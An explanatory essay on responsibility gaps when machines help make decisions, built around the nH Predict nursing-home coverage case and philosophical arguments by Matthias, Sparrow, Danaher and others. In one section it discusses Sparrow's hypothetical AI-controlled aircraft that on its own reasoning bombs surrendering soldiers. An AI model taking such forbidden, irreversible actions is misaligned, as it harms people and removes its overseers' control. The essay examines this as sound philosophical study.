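# Keeping people responsible when machines help make decisions

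## What responsibility requires, and how a machine can come between a person and a decision

Moral philosophers, lawyers and students of organisations all study responsibility for machine-assisted decisions, in which a computer system predicts, ranks, recommends or acts while a person or an institution officially decides. Insurers, courts, hospitals, welfare offices and armed forces all make some of their decisions this way. When one of those decisions does harm, the people it hurts may find that dozens of people took part and that none of them knew enough, or could have changed enough, to deserve the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which it seems someone should answer, though no person meets the conditions of responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn. Others have since applied it to much simpler software, and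 some doubt that the gaps are new or matter much.

### Frances Walter's seventeen days

In June 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home after surgeons repaired her left shoulder, which she had shattered in a fall. She was allergic to pain medicine. The reporter Casey Ross recounted her case in Marketplace's *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care*. Walter was insured through Medicare Advantage, the privatised branch of Medicare, which is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays an insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, however much care that member needs. Walter's insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care, and NaviHealth used a program called nH Predict.

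Ross and a colleague, Bob Herman, used records to reconstruct the case in a 2023 series for the health news outlet STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The program takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, searches a database of six million past patients for similar people, and produces a six-page report with an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. For Walter, it predicted a stay of 16.6 days. NaviHealth's assessments of whether she still qualified for coverage repeatedly referred to the program's predictions. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6 days and claimed that she had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria.

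On the 17th day, Security Health Plan stopped paying. Medical notes from that month put Walter's pain at the top of the scale. She could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help, and she was supposed to return to an apartment where she lived alone. While she fought the denial, she spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care. She died in December 2022.

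NaviHealth told STAT that it does not use the tool to make coverage determinations, only to tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. Security Health Plan declined to discuss the case, citing health privacy law. The medical director's own citation of the number is evidence against NaviHealth's account, and so is the timing. At a hearing in May 2023, published as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Examining Health Care Denials and Delays in Medicare Advantage* (2023), Senator Richard Blumenthal put into the record an nH Predict report with an expected stay of 16.6 days. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents older patients without charge, confirmed that it matched what she saw in practice, where a prediction with a decimal point was followed by a denial on the next whole day. Timing alone would be weak evidence, since a good forecast of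 recovery would also land near the right discharge date, but Walter had not recovered.

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020, after these events. According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, NaviHealth told its case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Under the 1% target, ten patients predicted to stay a total of 100 days could stay no more than 101 without their case manager missing it. The company replied that the figure was one measure among several and that it did not apply it to individual patients. A class action over the tool is still open. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) described the surviving question as one of contract. UnitedHealth's documents had told members that "clinical services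 staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs say that software made them. The court left that question undecided. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

Most accounts of moral responsibility share a few conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three: the person's action had some causal influence on the outcome, the person could know and consider the likely consequences, and the person was free to act otherwise. Writers on machines usually call the first and third conditions together control, and the second is knowledge. Both come in degrees, and ignorance excuses a person only if they could not reasonably have known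 better. For example, a doctor who could have read a patient's file but didn't cannot use ignorance of its contents as an excuse.

The people who built nH Predict knew how it worked and controlled its formula, but they had never heard of Frances Walter and had no say in her denial. The tool bases its prediction on an average over similar patients. Statisticians pointed out to STAT that patients sicker than the average will therefore look overdue for discharge when they are simply ill. Anyone who understood the method could have foreseen that there would be patients like Walter, even without knowing who they would be.

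NaviHealth's medical director came closest to being a reviewer, the person who checks, approves or overrides a machine's output. The director had a good deal of control, including the authority to say that Walter still qualified. It is unclear from the public account whether the director read the notes about her pain, but that may not matter much. Prashant Vaishnava, a former medical director at a similar firm, told STAT that a reviewer is responsible for everything in the file, whether it is two pages or 300. By that standard, the director either knew or should have known, so at least one person in the case plausibly meets the conditions of both control and knowledge.

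The staff who assembled the file are harder to judge, because they knew more about the patient than the physician did but had less power. Case managers told STAT that in later years they gathered the records, ran the program and recommended more care or a denial, and a physician made the final decision.

Security Health Plan held the contract and controlled the money, and it could have insisted on a fresh examination before it stopped paying. It is less clear what the insurer knew. Huberty (2023), in *Testimony for the United States Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, described insurers that rarely speak to a patient's doctors or read the records, and that leave the decision to contractors. If Security Health Plan worked this way, its ignorance was its own doing and does little to excuse it.

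The nurses and therapists at the bedside knew what Walter could and could not do, but they had no control over payment. Walter knew her own abilities best and could appeal, but the patients in Huberty's cases never received the prediction. Huberty learned that such reports existed only by taking cases as far as a judge and asking for the insurer's file. The judge in Walter's case had the power to reverse the result and used it, but more than a year late.

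The conditions of responsibility were still present in this case, but they were split between different people, and those who knew the most had the least control. The 16.6-day figure made this split workable, because someone who had never met Walter could use it in place of what the nurses knew.

### Many hands

Ministries and companies had this problem long before they had software. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called it the problem of many hands, meaning the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little to an outcome. Medicare's history has an example. In 1987, in *Fox v. Bowen*, a judge ruled that the private firms then handling Medicare claims could not use blanket rules to refuse physical therapy, and that each patient was entitled to an individual assessment. Critics accuse nH Predict of doing roughly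 what those paper rules did.

Computing increases the number of people who contribute to an outcome. The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and a weak response to the first accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, concluded that it was hard to place the blame on a single person, since no one's mistake would necessarily have killed anyone without the others. Yet many of those people could have acted differently. A responsibility gap in the strict sense exists only when everybody behaved reasonably and harm still occurred. When fault is divided among many people, it exists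 but takes work to find. Victims may be unable to tell the two situations apart.

When the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case asked who had taken part in decisions to issue notices ending coverage, the company said that thousands of current and former employees had done so across the whole proposed class. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had to consider that number when deciding how many names the company must produce.

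A machine also changes how the people who contribute to a decision relate to one another. Designers settle in advance how a whole class of decisions will be made, sometimes years before those decisions take effect, and they seldom see the people affected. The staff who do see those people may not know how the designers' choices produced the figure on the screen. In an office without software, a clerk who is puzzled by a colleague's conclusion can ask the colleague about it.

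### From information to action

How much a machine comes between a person and a decision depends on what the machine does and what it leaves for the person to do.

| What the machine does | What remains for the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Interpret it and decide | A warship's display identifies nearby aircraft |
| Ranks options | Choose, often from near the top | A search engine orders its results |
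| Recommends | Accept, change or reject | A diagnostic program proposes a disease |
| Acts unless stopped | Notice trouble in time and step in | A car steers itself under a driver's supervision |
| Acts alone | Set limits beforehand, repair harm afterwards | A filter deletes posts that no one has read |

A naval disaster suggests that a machine can weaken people's responsibility even when it only informs them, and that danger does not grow steadily down the table. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, an advanced system for tracking and targeting. Two other American warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the *Vincennes*' identification because they assumed that its crew had better information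 from Aegis. For those two captains, Aegis was only a supposed source of information on another ship, yet their trust in it kept them from voicing a correct judgment.

Nor does a program's place in the table follow from its code. Former NaviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the problem lay in how the company applied nH Predict, and several of them had found it useful for understanding a patient's needs. In their account the predicted date had served as a guide before the takeover and became a target afterwards. Managers told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the projected day, and anyone who wanted more time for a patient had to interrupt a process already under way. On that account, management had moved a tool that informed most of the way to one that acts unless stopped, and it could do so without touching the software. The organisation that puts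 a machine to use in its own decisions, the deployer, made that change, and the developer need not have known. (NaviHealth happened to be both.)

The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", meaning that the machine's output has no effect until a person approves it. If the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, engineers often say "on the loop" instead. UnitedHealth's defence relies on having a human in the loop. It told STAT that medical directors make the adverse decisions and apply Medicare's criteria. That may be true, but it doesn't establish what those directors know about a case, how long they have to decide or what happens to them if they refuse to approve the output. In 2021 NaviHealth employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking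 at everything we're doing". The company said it trains its physicians to read every document. If the supervisor was right, the physician had the final say but was exercising little judgment.

### Four things that can go missing

So far "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this is too narrow, and that the responsibility gap is at least four gaps with different causes. The distinction is useful because a remedy for one gap can leave the others unchanged.

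Culpability, the familiar kind of responsibility, means deserving blame for a wrong because of what one intended, knew or could control. To show how a harm can occur without anyone being culpable, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a crash involving a partly automated car. One company built the car, another its digital systems, and a third the machine-learning component, which learns in part from other drivers' trips. Separate agencies set the standards, regulate traffic and license the driver. A different arrangement would have prevented the crash, but no individual could have predicted or prevented it, so each has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if such excuses become routine, people who can count on escaping blame will have less reason to take care, and victims will be less likely to receive compensation. Victims may also be left angry with no one they can rightly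 blame, which can lead to a search for a scapegoat. The Walter case is a poor example of this gap in culpability because the medical director had, or should have had, what was needed to decide differently.

The nursing-home case is a much better example of missing answerability. A person is answerable when they are able, and rightly expected, to give their reasons to the people affected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this moral accountability. It need not involve blame, and they think people should want it, since being able to say why one acted is part of understanding one's own conduct. Their example is a doctor who relies on a diagnostic program and cannot tell the patient why it reached its result, though the doctor may have done nothing wrong. Nursing-home patients lacked an explanation because someone chose not to give one, not because the mathematics prevented it. According to Huberty,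 the notice that coverage will end gives no reason, and the letter that follows, titled "Detailed Explanation of Non-coverage", has no more than a few sentences about the patient. A hospital employee in Massachusetts told STAT that insurers answered requests for an explanation with "That's proprietary."

Public accountability is the duty of officials and institutions to explain their decisions to a forum that can question and sanction them, such as a court or a parliament. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how automation can undermine this duty. Caseworkers in older welfare offices met citizens and used discretion. Automation moves much of that discretion to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who choose the data, many of whom work for private contractors. Legislators hardly ever question their choices. Medicare Advantage moves decisions further from officials,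 since private insurers run a public benefit and may hire another private company to manage part of it. In 2023 the Food and Drug Administration evaluated AI models that doctors used to detect disease, but regulators did not check the tools that insurers used in deciding whether to pay for treatment. The plaintiffs in Minnesota needed a court order to learn who sits on UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board.

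Active responsibility means seeing one's duty to prevent harm and acting on it. Some people do not see the duty. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a sincere, well-meaning technology manager whose education and working culture have taught her that the side effects of her products are not her concern. Others see the duty but lack the skill, support or nerve to act on it. NaviHealth's former case managers were in this second group. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told STAT that meeting her targets meant disregarding what patients needed. The company dismissed her in 2023, by her account for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the one for length of stay. Another former employee, who reviewed patients' charts, described being "part of this gear that's turning". These people already saw their duty, so better information about the algorithm would hardly have helped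 them.

The four can fail separately. The judge who ruled for Walter made the insurer liable for her bills, which repaired some of the harm. But a ruling about payment can be made without anyone deserving blame, and it does not require anyone to explain to her why a medical director preferred a prediction to her chart, or to treat the next patient differently.

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) reports that in June 2024 insurers refused 12% of requests, patients or their care providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they were asked to reconsider. For refusals issued by NaviHealth, the reversal rate was 97%, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage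 Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. These were refusals to admit patients, whereas Walter's insurer cut short a stay that had already begun, and we can't tell from the figures what part any algorithm played. People probably also appeal their strongest cases, so it doesn't follow that 97% of all the refusals were wrong. The figures still bear on the knowledge condition. An insurer may be unable to foresee which refusals are mistaken, but once it has reversed nearly every one that was appealed, it has reason to check the rest.

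### Five positions

Writers divide roughly into five camps. The first follows Matthias in arguing that nobody can predict or control what a learning machine will do, so nobody deserves blame for the result, and a society must either stop using such machines or stop blaming people for what they do. The second replies that this gap in responsibility is familiar or harmless, since bridges sometimes collapse through no one's fault and we accept this if the builders took every reasonable precaution. The third, which includes Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, thinks engineers and institutions can design systems that keep people responsible through "meaningful human control", which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and its behaviour can be traced to a person who understands both the system and their own role. The fourth holds that organisations determine who is held responsible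 by how they divide authority, information and risk, and that they sometimes leave the blame with a "moral crumple zone", a person who had little control over the failure. The fifth sees responsibility as a habit of noticing, asking and giving reasons, which a society has to practise and can lose.

The camps disagree about whether a machine's unpredictable behaviour excuses the people who chose to rely on it, or whether they were at fault for relying on it. They also disagree about whether anything is still owed to a victim who has been fully compensated and whom no one has wronged. The third and fourth camps differ over whether good design can give a reviewer real control when an employer's targets work against it. The fifth doubts that designs or rules will keep working for long among people who no longer expect to be asked for their reasons.

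## The case that learning machines leave no one to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines stops working once machines learn. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what it will do, so someone who starts it knows what to expect and accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same division applies even to candles, which have no manual. Someone who burns down their own house with a candle has themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes they can blame the manufacturer, because nobody expects candles to explode. In both cases responsibility follows control, and the operator's control depends on being able to predict what the thing will do.

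The argument then runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and can choose to make it do something else.
2. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. So when it does harm because of something it has learned, neither of them is responsible for that harm.
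4. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

If all this is right, some harms will have no responsible author, and there will be more of them as learning machines spread.

To support the link between control and responsibility, Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, or anyone else, and society absorbs the cost. So he accepts that blameless accidents happened before machines could learn, but he worries that they will become a normal result of using machines.

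Most of the paper argues that nobody can predict these machines. A conventional programmer writes every line and can find and fix any error. An expert system reasons from explicit rules. Its author no longer controls the order in which the system applies the rules, but can still read and correct them. A neural network has a large table of numerical weights instead of readable rules, so people can find out what it has learned only by testing it. A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error, often while already in use, so test results go out of date. Its makers also have to let it make mistakes so that it can improve.

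One of his examples is a set of lifts in an office tower that learn where to wait for passengers. Suppose they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible value, but could not have predicted this wait.

Matthias argues that adding a human reviewer would not help, because people use these machines where the machines are faster than a person or have better information, or where no expert is available. His example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells, used in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. His argument holds for some machines, but many institutions have an expert available and use the machine anyway, as NaviHealth did in Frances Walter's case.

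In a 2023 Irish Times interview, *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, he said that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss". He added that AI was not the main problem, since societies had already stopped holding large companies and the very rich responsible for much of what they do. This complaint differs from the one in his paper, because a company that escapes the consequences of something it understood and controlled is culpable, and the failure is in enforcement.

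### A weapon that chooses its targets

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The system did not malfunction or make a targeting error. Its information was correct, and it had a reason to bomb them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the aircraft is controlled by a machine.

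The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the buyer accepted that risk. Sparrow puts more weight on the fact that a system that learns and acts on its own can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

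The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for blame, because an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land off target and is responsible if it does. Sparrow accepts this comparison if "autonomous" only means "unpredictable". But armies want autonomous weapons because they expect them to be more reliable than artillery, so autonomy must mean more than unpredictability. If the weapon chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible.

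That leaves the machine. Holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires something that can suffer, in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. No weapon in existence or in development came close. (One that did would defeat its own purpose, since losing it in battle would matter as much as losing a soldier.)

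Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, because this is owed to the enemy and their grieving relatives. He concludes that it would be wrong to use weapons that leave no one to answer for the deaths they cause. Requiring a person to approve each attack solves the problem only for a while, because combat is getting faster, enemies can jam the link to the operator, and a country that removes the person gains an advantage that others will want to match.

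The step about the commanding officer is the hardest to accept. It requires a machine autonomous enough to take responsibility away from the officer but not autonomous enough to bear any itself, and Sparrow admits that the sense in which the machine "could" choose otherwise remains somewhat mysterious. He offers child soldiers as evidence that this middle ground exists. They make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, but they are too young to be fully responsible for those choices. Yet most people would blame a commander who sends children into battle more than one who sends adults. The commander's lack of control over the children is part of what makes sending them wrong.

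A real case somewhat like the imagined one may already have occurred. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* cites a report by a UN panel of experts on Libya that says a drone called the Kargu-2 may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers with no data link to its operator. But a drone can operate without a data link and still not be autonomous in Sparrow's sense. If it follows a fixed program after launch, it is closer to the artillery shell, and whoever launched it can answer for it.

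### Someone to punish

Victims can receive compensation even when nobody is to blame. A law can make manufacturers pay regardless of fault, or an insurance fund can pay. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), therefore regards gaps in compensation as fairly easy to fill and worries instead about gaps in punishment.

Psychologists have found that people who see a wrong usually want to punish someone, and that they base the punishment more on what the person deserves than on what would deter others. As robots do more work, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. Danaher argues that often no one will deserve it. On the usual accounts, deserving punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and ordinary carelessness is not enough. Robots don't have the right kind of mind for any of these. Their makers will seldom have intended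 the harm or recklessly ignored it, and any remaining blame will be divided among a large team and too small to match a harm such as a death. The result is a "retribution gap" between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves.

One way to close the gap would be to make company executives answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher cites the precedent of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for atrocities his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know about the atrocities. Many people thought the Allies had punished the wrong man. The public's wish for a culprit could produce more such scapegoats, or manufacturers could exploit that wish by building robots that attract the blame themselves. If the courts refuse to punish anyone, people may lose respect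 for the law and turn to vigilantism.

This claim is weaker than it may seem. Danaher concedes that someone who believes in punishing people because they deserve it has nothing to regret if nobody deserves it. The problem comes from the desire to punish, which can change or rest on a mistake. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) makes this objection and tries to discredit the retributive intuitions themselves. Danaher thought in 2016 that the retribution gap could give opponents of retribution a better hearing, and he later defended some responsibility gaps as a good thing. But even if the desire is a mistake, people will keep acting on it for some time, so the warning about scapegoats still applies.

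### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into mathematics. They consider groups of people and AI agents who influence one another in a loop. For example, a diagnostic model informs a program that recommends treatments, the program advises a physician, and the physician's notes go back into the diagnostic model. They then state four axioms that any fair division of responsibility among the members should satisfy:

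- **Attributability.** Only members whose actions made a difference to an outcome can have a share of the responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability Bound.** Nobody's share can be larger than the probability of that outcome given what they did and what they knew at the time. Someone who could see only a 30% chance of it can bear at most 30% of the responsibility.
- **Non-Vacuity.** At least one member's share must be above some minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread so thinly that it means nothing.
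- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem also requires a measure of autonomy, which Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how often an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest product among the AI agents in the loop is *a*, and the total number of members, human and artificial, is *n*.

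The proof is short. Some outcomes depend only on how the members of the loop respond to one another, so by Attributability nobody outside it can have a share. Inside the loop, everyone who tries to predict such an outcome has to predict an AI agent whose reasoning is partly hidden from them. A lemma concludes that none of them can give the outcome a probability above 1 − *a*. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can then be above 1 − *a* either, and all the shares together come to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires a total of 1. If *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, the total cannot reach 1, and no division of responsibility satisfies the axioms. (Non-Vacuity plays no part in the contradiction.)

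With three members, the threshold is two-thirds. At *a* = 0.7, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves 10% with nobody. Audits and oversight boards cannot remove that remainder unless they make the agents less autonomous. In the worked examples, *a* is 0.175 for a clinic and 0.621 for a trading firm, so both fall below the threshold, though the firm only just. Tibebu and Shemtaga have not measured any real organisation. They chose these numbers as illustrations, and their simulations of 3,000 random groups test whether the model is consistent with itself.

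An opponent should reject the Foreseeability Bound. Suppose someone loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. The shooter could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so the axiom allows them at most a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else did anything, so the other five-sixths absurdly belongs to nobody. Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, so the axioms contradict each other even in a case with one person, no loop and no AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga base the axiom partly on a legal idea that liability should scale with the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that idea is for cases where a court doesn't know who caused the harm, and it doesn't reduce a known culprit's blame for harm that was unlikely beforehand.

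A related problem is that the lemma equates being unable to see into an agent's reasoning with giving the harm a low probability. Someone who knows from past records that an agent fails nine times out of ten can put the chance of the next failure at 90% without understanding the agent at all. So the lemma is false for common harms. For rare harms, the shares are tiny whether or not the agents are autonomous, as the revolver shows.

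Completeness is also open to question. *Responsibility and the ‘Pie Fallacy’* (2021) argues that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide, because one person's degree of responsibility does not depend on anyone else's. Two people who plan a murder together can each be fully responsible for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga answer that asking for a smaller total only raises the threshold, but this reply still assumes that the shares must add up to some total. They accept that the impossibility disappears if the group as a whole can bear responsibility.

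Some responsibility gaps appear without any machines. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, when everyone has perfect information, only an arrangement it calls an "elected dictatorship" guarantees that some single member is responsible for a group's decision. That is a good reason to be careful about how committees make decisions, but it isn't evidence that AI has made responsibility impossible.

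### Predicting the harm or knowing the risk

The Foreseeability Bound is a precise version of an assumption Matthias also makes, that people are responsible for a harm only to the extent that they could have predicted it. Everyday judgments about responsibility don't work this way. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, or whether it will bite at all. Dogs also learn, and sometimes they learn things their owners don't want them to. The owner is still to blame for a bite, because they knew that dogs bite and could have used a lead.

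Drug makers are in a similar position. Suppose a company knows that its drug will seriously harm about one patient in ten thousand but can't tell which patients. It has to test the drug, warn doctors, watch for reports of harm and withdraw the drug if the risk turns out too high. A company that does all this may be blameless when a patient dies. But if it hides the trial results, nobody would accept the excuse that it could not have predicted this particular death.

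The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more exact version of the idea, from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person is liable only if they were at fault in making a harm too likely and the harm that happened was of the same sort. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) builds on duties of this kind that come with a role, such as a driver's duty to guard against collisions or a surgeon's duty to guard against injuries during operations. On this account, the people who oversee, deploy and supply AI agents have such duties too, so several people may be responsible for the same harm. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) applies similar reasoning to lawyers who file documents containing material that AI made up and then plead that the program is a black box. The lawyer who signs remains responsible because these programs are known to make things up.

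By this standard, Matthias's examples look weak. A long wait is an obvious problem to expect with a lift, and the manufacturer could add a fixed rule that sends a car to anybody who has waited five minutes. Another example is a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. A collision is an obvious risk with a machine that moves around a family home, even if nobody programmed it to gallop, and a speed limit would have reduced that risk. The makers of the cancer program knew that it would raise false alarms and accepted them in order to miss fewer cancers. They may well be blameless, but only because they made a reasonable choice about a risk they understood.

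Matthias anticipated part of this objection in his footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but distinguishes this from being responsible for what a lift then does. He adds that knowing 97% of lifts work almost perfectly is not enough, because a statistic is no guarantee against error. This asks too much, since surgeons and drug makers have no guarantee either. But the distinction between taking a risk and causing a particular harm does affect how much blame someone deserves. Danaher considers whether building any highly autonomous machine could count as reckless, and replies that this would be unfair to designers if they could not reasonably have expected the machine's behaviour.

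A pessimist has a stronger argument, which is that with some machines even the kinds of harm are unknown. People have had thousands of years to learn what dogs do, and a drug company can run trials. But a general-purpose AI agent may take hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes, and the user can't foresee all of them. This makes it hard to apply the law of negligence, which covers only foreseeable injury. The problem arises even if the agent doesn't learn in use. A warning that "something may go wrong" is too vague for the user to know what precautions to take.

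This argument works better for users than for developers, who can test an agent before they release it and monitor it afterwards. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer cannot credibly call an outcome unforeseeable if its own system could have predicted it, and notes that courts already use manufacturers' internal risk assessments as evidence of what they knew. But *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that scattered groups of programmers build together, or that keep running with no identifiable owner. Whoever released such an agent may still be to blame, but the victims will be unable to find them.

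Someone who doesn't know what harm a machine might do is at least aware of that, and can keep the machine away from anything important until they find out. Sparrow's conclusion depends on this kind of judgment. If it is wrong to send a weapon into battle because nobody could answer for what it does, then an officer who sends it anyway can be blamed for doing so. The argument that no one is to blame then applies only to kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect, from machines that people tested carefully and had good reason to use.

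## The case that there is no gap, or that a gap can be harmless

Even if some harms do fall into that remainder and nobody deserves blame for them, it takes further argument to show that anything has gone wrong. Some philosophers deny that such cases leave a gap, because someone can still answer for the decision to use the machine. Peter Königs accepts that gaps can occur but doubts that they matter. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks people should welcome some of them. These claims don't fit together well, though they are easy to confuse. Danaher's, for example, assumes that gaps exist, which the first claim denies.

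### Control over the risk

In Sparrow's bomber example, the commanding officer escapes blame because their orders do not determine what the aircraft does. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. His main point, as Oimann and Tollon (2025) summarise it in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, is that a commander who cannot control a particular harm can still control the risk of it. Himmelreich treats this as a step towards the more general view that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

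*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* defends a similar idea with the example of a person with epilepsy who drives despite knowing they might have a seizure, has one and seriously injures a cyclist. Like the owner of the loose dog, the driver is responsible because they knew about the risk and chose to take it. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knowing that such weapons sometimes kill civilians is responsible for the same reason.

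If the driver in the example had gone ten years without a seizure and a doctor had cleared them to drive, there would be little to blame them for, though they would still have chosen to take the risk and could say why. Himmelreich's argument therefore gives stronger grounds for holding someone answerable than for blaming them. It also depends on what the commander could have known. An officer whom the manufacturer misled about a weapon's error rate can answer for trusting the manufacturer, and perhaps for little else.

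### Asking for reasons

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) also denies the gap, but for different reasons. Danaher reconstructs part of Tigard's case as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for a machine's action to a person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then the demand for someone to blame is mistaken, and there is still no gap.

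This is reasonable as a claim about blame, but a victim may want other things, and Tigard's own account of responsibility explains why. He draws on the philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker, who distinguish several forms of responsibility. One is blame or punishment, which *Owning Decisions* (2024) calls accountability and is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call culpability. Another is attributability, which means treating an action as an expression of someone's character. The third is answerability, which need not involve blame, so it can be fair to demand an explanation from a deployer even when it would be unfair to punish them.

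Tigard also thinks that our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to include machines. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) notes that we already fine corporations, though a corporation is unlikely to respond to punishment as a person would. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), he proposes that designers build some devices, such as robotic assistants, to recognise and respond to demands for an answer. People deal with these devices every day and hardly ever meet the developers. He concedes that a machine cannot be answerable in the full human sense, and he does not claim that we must treat it as if it were. Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher of technology, holds that only humans can give reasons, so a human should have the job of answering for the machine.

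Frances Walter's case supports Coeckelbergh's view. A talking version of nH Predict could have told her that similar patients usually left after about 16.6 days, but not why a medical director trusted that number over the notes about her pain. It also would have had no authority to change the decision when she objected. *Find the Gap* (2024) likewise argues that we should demand answers from the people who design and use a system, because they can understand a moral reason and do better next time. A machine's explanation might still help a patient write an appeal. The danger is that a company will provide that explanation and no person to talk to. Tigard anticipates a similar objection, that machines that give answers might deceive people and push them further out of decisions.

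### An older quarrel about blame

Himmelreich and Tigard reach the same conclusion but hardly engage with each other's arguments. Oimann and Tollon trace this to a dispute much older than learning machines. Until the 1960s, most philosophers assumed that people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as the ability to do otherwise, and that others are justified in holding them responsible because they are responsible. In 1962 P. F. Strawson drew attention to the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. Many readers think he reversed the order, so that our practices of resenting, forgiving and thanking people determine who is responsible.

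If most adults began to blame toddlers as they blame one another, someone who bases responsibility on capacities could easily say that the adults were wrong, because toddlers lack the capacities it requires. Someone who bases responsibility on the practice of holding people responsible would have to say that resentment doesn't fit a toddler, and then explain what makes it fit anyone.

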